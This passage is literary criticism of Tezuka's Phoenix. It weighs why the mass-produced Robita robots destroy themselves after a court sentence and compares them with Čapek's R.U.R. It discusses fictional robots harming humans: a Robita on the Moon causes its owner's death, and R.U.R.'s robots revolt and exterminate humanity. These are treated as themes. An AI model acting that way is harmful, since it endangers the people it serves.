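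Leona's humanity is still evidence that the Robitas might feel. A warm manner alone proves little about what a robot feels, but the Robitas may have theirs from a man who did feel. This isn't proof, because feeling may depend on something in a living brain that Nielsen or Weekday failed to carry over. But it is a good reason to take the possibility seriously, especially since the court could not reverse its sentence afterwards. A court that knew about Leona should at least have waited until somebody had questioned the Robitas about what they felt and what had happened in the field.

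## Why the Robitas destroy themselves

The Robitas die when the court condemns one group of them, so the ruling clearly set off the suicide. But it does not explain why robots that the court had not condemned also chose to die. Badman offers three interpretations in one sentence: the suicide fulfills Leona's wish to die, rejects immortality, and shows self-determination. Only self-determination is something the robots might have been aiming for. The other two interpretations concern what their deaths mean to a reader who knows about Leona.

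### Leona's wish to die

Leona begged Dr. Nielsen either to let him die or to make him entirely a robot. Doc Weekday made him a robot, or half of one, and Badman reads the suicide 546 years later as fulfilling his wish to die. The phoenix had warned Leona that society would not let him stay dead, and in a sense it was right, because the manufacturers kept producing him.

The wish is less convincing as a motive. The first Robita's memories of Leona had faded, so the units of 3030 probably didn't know about it. They might have inherited a leaning toward death without the memory behind it, but the line would then have lived with that leaning for centuries. Wanting to die was also not Leona's final wish, since he later eloped with Chihiro. Chihiro never asks to die in any of the accounts.

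The wish is better read as a pattern Tezuka lays out for the reader. He shows the suicide early and reveals its link to Leona only later, so Badman writes that the suicide "becomes" the fulfillment of the wish. Nobody has to intend such a fulfillment, just as a woman can end up living in the house her grandfather always wanted to buy without knowing he wanted it.

Weariness with immortality is a similarly incomplete explanation, because it doesn't account for the timing of the suicide. Leona burned the phoenix's blood because he saw no reason to live forever. The manufacturers then gave him something close to the immortality his relatives wanted, since another Robita could carry on when one wore out, and the suicide almost ended that. But if the Robitas were tired of living, they had as much reason to die before the trial as after it, since the court's sentence didn't make a long life more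 tedious.

Self-determination fits the timing much better. The court had just shown that humans could dispose of Robitas by the batch, and the remaining units made that decision themselves. But their self-determination was limited if death was the only thing they could decide. Leona ran off with Chihiro when a corporation refused to sell her, but Badman doesn't mention the Robitas running away, refusing to work or asking for anything. If they were protesting, he records no demand, and hardly any of them would have been left to benefit if the humans had given way. Despair would explain the same behavior. Each unit had learned that people who loved the model would still destroy it after an accident, and it may have concluded that nothing it did would help.

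### Rebirth and the life force

According to the official *Phoenix* page, robots are also reborn. If so, the Robitas' deaths are not the end of them, although the page does not mention their mass suicide.

Godart mentions robots only in discussing *Metropolis*, Tezuka's 1949 manga, where he sees Tezuka exploring a possibly fluid boundary between humans and robots. He does not discuss Robita, but he explains why a robot might have a place in the cycle. As a medical student in Osaka, Tezuka watched a patient die with a beautiful, peaceful expression, "like a Buddha". Tezuka came away thinking that a human body holds, for an instant, one small part of a large life force, and that this part might leave the body and begin a new life elsewhere. In October 1988, a few months before his death, he told students that the earth and the sun have this force too, and that "everything is alive".

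Tezuka had drawn the same idea in "Future". The phoenix shows the smallest particle of matter to Masato, the young man who outlives everyone else, and there is a living being at its nucleus. If every particle contains life, so does a robot's metal body. Godart connects this to the Buddhist idea that all of reality, including things that feel nothing, shares in the Buddha's nature. Odori (2022), in *ロボット・宗教・ジェンダー* ("Robots, Religion, Gender"), suggests that a related belief, that even plants and the land attain buddhahood, encourages people to see this nature in androids. His example is an android of the bodhisattva Kannon, introduced at Kōdaiji temple in Kyoto in 2019, which gives talks on the Heart Sutra.

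One could therefore read the suicide as a homecoming. Godart finds Tezuka's outlook very close to that of Inoue Enryō (1858–1919), a Buddhist philosopher who described death as the return of a small spirit to the great spirit of the universe, from which it had split off. "Future" contains a happier version of what happens to Leona and Chihiro. Masato loves Tamami, a creature who has taken the form of a girl. After she dies, he watches life evolve again over ages, then enters the phoenix's body, finds her there and merges with her. Readers of *COM* had seen that ending two years before "Resurrection" began, and some may have hoped the Robitas were on their way to the same place. Neither Godart nor the official page makes this connection.

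Tezuka is unlikely to have meant the mass suicide as a welcome release. According to Godart, his last message to the next generation was to respect life. Buddhism was originally concerned with escaping the cycle of suffering and rebirth, but the modern Japanese thought to which Godart links Tezuka had come to affirm life instead. Rebirth also undercuts the idea that Leona finally gets his wish, since a being that returns in another form has not escaped living. At most, rebirth explains what happens to the Robitas after they die. It gives them no reason to die, and nothing suggests that they believed in it.

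### Copies of one mind

A simpler explanation, which neither Badman nor the official page mentions, is that the Robitas are copies of one mind and may well all react the same way to the same news. The mass suicide would then be one decision carried out by many bodies, and its size would tell us little about how good the reasons were. Agreement among a thousand people is some evidence for a conclusion if they reached it independently, but the Robitas' agreement would be no more reliable than the judgment of one Robita, just as a thousand copies of a calculator are no more reliable than one.

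This makes the Robitas' unanimity less mysterious. Human groups rarely agree completely about anything, least of all about dying, and it would be strange if every Robita had separately developed a theory of immortality.

This explanation has two weaknesses. First, the Robitas had led separate lives and were no longer exact copies by 3030. A Robita whose family adored it had different experiences from one that spent its time in a warehouse, so the reaction would have to come from something basic enough in their shared design to outweigh those differences. Second, they may have talked to each other and agreed on a plan, in which case the similarity of their minds only made agreement easier.

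The other weakness of the copying explanation is that it accounts for why the Robitas all acted alike, but not for why they destroyed themselves. Identical minds could just as well have all gone back to work. A reader who accepts the explanation still has to decide whether their shared mind acted out of protest, despair or some other motive. Copying also doesn't show that the choice was mechanical. If identical twins both refuse a bribe, each has made a choice, even if we could have predicted it from their characters.

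### The unit on the Moon

One Robita, working for an owner on the Moon, heard the same news, or at least wanted the same thing, but could not join the others. Its very different circumstances make it the closest thing in the story to a test of these explanations, although a single case is weak evidence.

The copying explanation would lead us to expect its wish to join them, but attachment could also explain it. The other units are the only beings of its kind, and a Robita might want to die with them out of loyalty, whatever it thought of the court. Badman's description of the unit as "unable to join his fellows" fits both explanations.

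The owner's death is the best evidence that the mass suicide was a protest, because the unit causes it while trying to prove its humanity to a human being. If the other Robitas wanted to prove the same thing, their suicide was a kind of argument that they were more than products, since a product does what its owner wants and no owner wanted this. But it is weak proof, because machines also destroy themselves and kill people when they break down. An owner who already believed that Robitas were faulty would only feel confirmed.

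How bad the killing is depends on what the robot intended. Badman first writes that the robot "causes its owner's death", but later that the Robitas' humanity takes its ultimate form in "suicide and murder". Murder normally requires intent, and a death in a struggle may not qualify. He also wonders whether this shows that man cannot escape his worse nature. If so, the Robitas inherited that nature from Leona along with the warm manner that children liked.

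Either way, the Robitas are no longer pure victims. The court wrongly blamed a group of them for a death, and then a Robita did cause one. This doesn't vindicate the court, since the owner died after the sentence, and perhaps because of what the sentence had led to. The Robitas were still wronged, even if they weren't all harmless. But anyone who explains the suicide by saying that copies react alike also has to accept that many of the gentle household Robitas might have done the same to an owner in the same position.

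Then, in 3344, Saruta lands and the last Robita decides to stay with him. This choice would be surprising if every copy had inherited a settled wish to die from Leona. It is easier to understand if the Robitas could not bear their situation in 3030, when the people they served had turned against them. The last unit apparently finds a reason to carry on once it has one person who is glad of its company. Badman sees the closing speech as pointing back to man's better nature.

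Saruta may be a little generous when he says that Robita "falls in love". Anime News Network's entry for the English edition of *Phoenix* uses the word "acquire" for how he gets Robita, as if the robot were property, and a robot that attaches itself to the next available human is doing roughly what its makers built it to do. Saruta is also lonely and laughing at his luck. Still, he is the first person since Leona to talk about love between a human and a robot as a real possibility. Leona saw ordinary people as monsters and a robot as a woman, while Saruta is treated as a monster by women and finds a robot that doesn't seem to mind him.

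The unit's behavior best supports attachment as the explanation. It wanted to be with the other Robitas, then fought to make a human recognize it, then stayed with a human who welcomed it. Despair at losing all such ties would also explain the suicide. Protest explains the struggle with the owner but not the decision to stay.

### The robots of *R.U.R.*

In *R.U.R.* (1920), the play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek that introduced the word "robot", mass-produced robots revolt and exterminate humanity rather than destroy themselves. Kodama's *大量生産されるロボット* ("Mass-Produced Robots") argues that mass production sets the play apart from other stories of artificial people. In those stories, one mad scientist usually builds one creature, and Kodama counts Tezuka's Astro Boy among these handmade figures. Čapek's play opens with a company director dictating a letter about an order for 15,000 robots,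 and the warehouse holds 347,000 more. Kodama mentions Robita only in passing, as a very interesting case of identical robots.

Robita belongs to both types. A half-mad doctor makes the first one by hand, for two particular people, and industry copies it afterwards. The first Robita already has feelings, and the factory reproduces them along with the arms and the antennae. In *R.U.R.*, by contrast, the robots are designed as the cheapest possible workers, without anything that is useless for work. A scientist, Dr. Gall, later gives several hundred of them souls because a woman named Helena wants him to, and in the last act one robot declares that terror and pain turned them from machines into souls.

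The two groups of robots also want different things. Radius, a leader of Čapek's robots, wants first to have no master and then to be master over people. His robots spare only the builder Alquist, because he works with his hands as they do. The Moon unit wants a human to acknowledge it. Robots who want that would gain nothing by wiping out humanity, since nobody would be left to acknowledge them.

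Baba (2007) observes that fictional robots since *R.U.R.* have mostly rebelled against humans, and Sun Minqiao, a researcher at Nagoya University, describes Tezuka's "gentle robots" as an oddity beside the dangerous ones of Western and prewar Japanese fiction. The mass suicide can be read as a gentle robots' version of revolt, though the owner's death on the Moon does not fit that reading neatly.

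Both works end with affection. In R.U.R., Alquist, the last human, sends out two robots who love each other as a new Adam and Eve. Kodama argues that the play celebrates life as a stream larger than any individual, which passes from humans to robots. This stream resembles Tezuka's life force, but Tezuka does not let the Robitas carry it on. The last remaining Robita helps Saruta with his extinct animals, and in "Future" the phoenix tells Saruta that his efforts are in vain.

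### The 2004 television version

Tezuka Productions adapted "Resurrection" as two episodes of its 2004 *Phoenix* series and apparently cut the Robitas. In Prime Video's summary, Leona is caught in an explosion at a laboratory on the Moon, and his lost memories include Saruta's research on the energy in the phoenix's feather. *Resurrection, Pt. 2* (2020), Apple TV's summary, adds that Chihiro deactivates herself to protect Leona, who now has an immortal body and makes a last choice. Neither summary mentions a merging, a trial or a mass suicide, and the cast credits list Robita only under "Future".

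The adaptation keeps a robot that ends its own existence, but gives it an obvious motive. Chihiro acts for someone she loves, and he benefits. The Robitas' deaths save no one, not even the condemned group, so readers have to look for a motive. The change also removes the question of whether many copies can make one choice, and leaves immortality as one man's dilemma. When Robita appears in the "Future" episodes, viewers meet it much as the readers of *COM* did in the 1960s, as an old scientist's clumsy assistant with no backstory.
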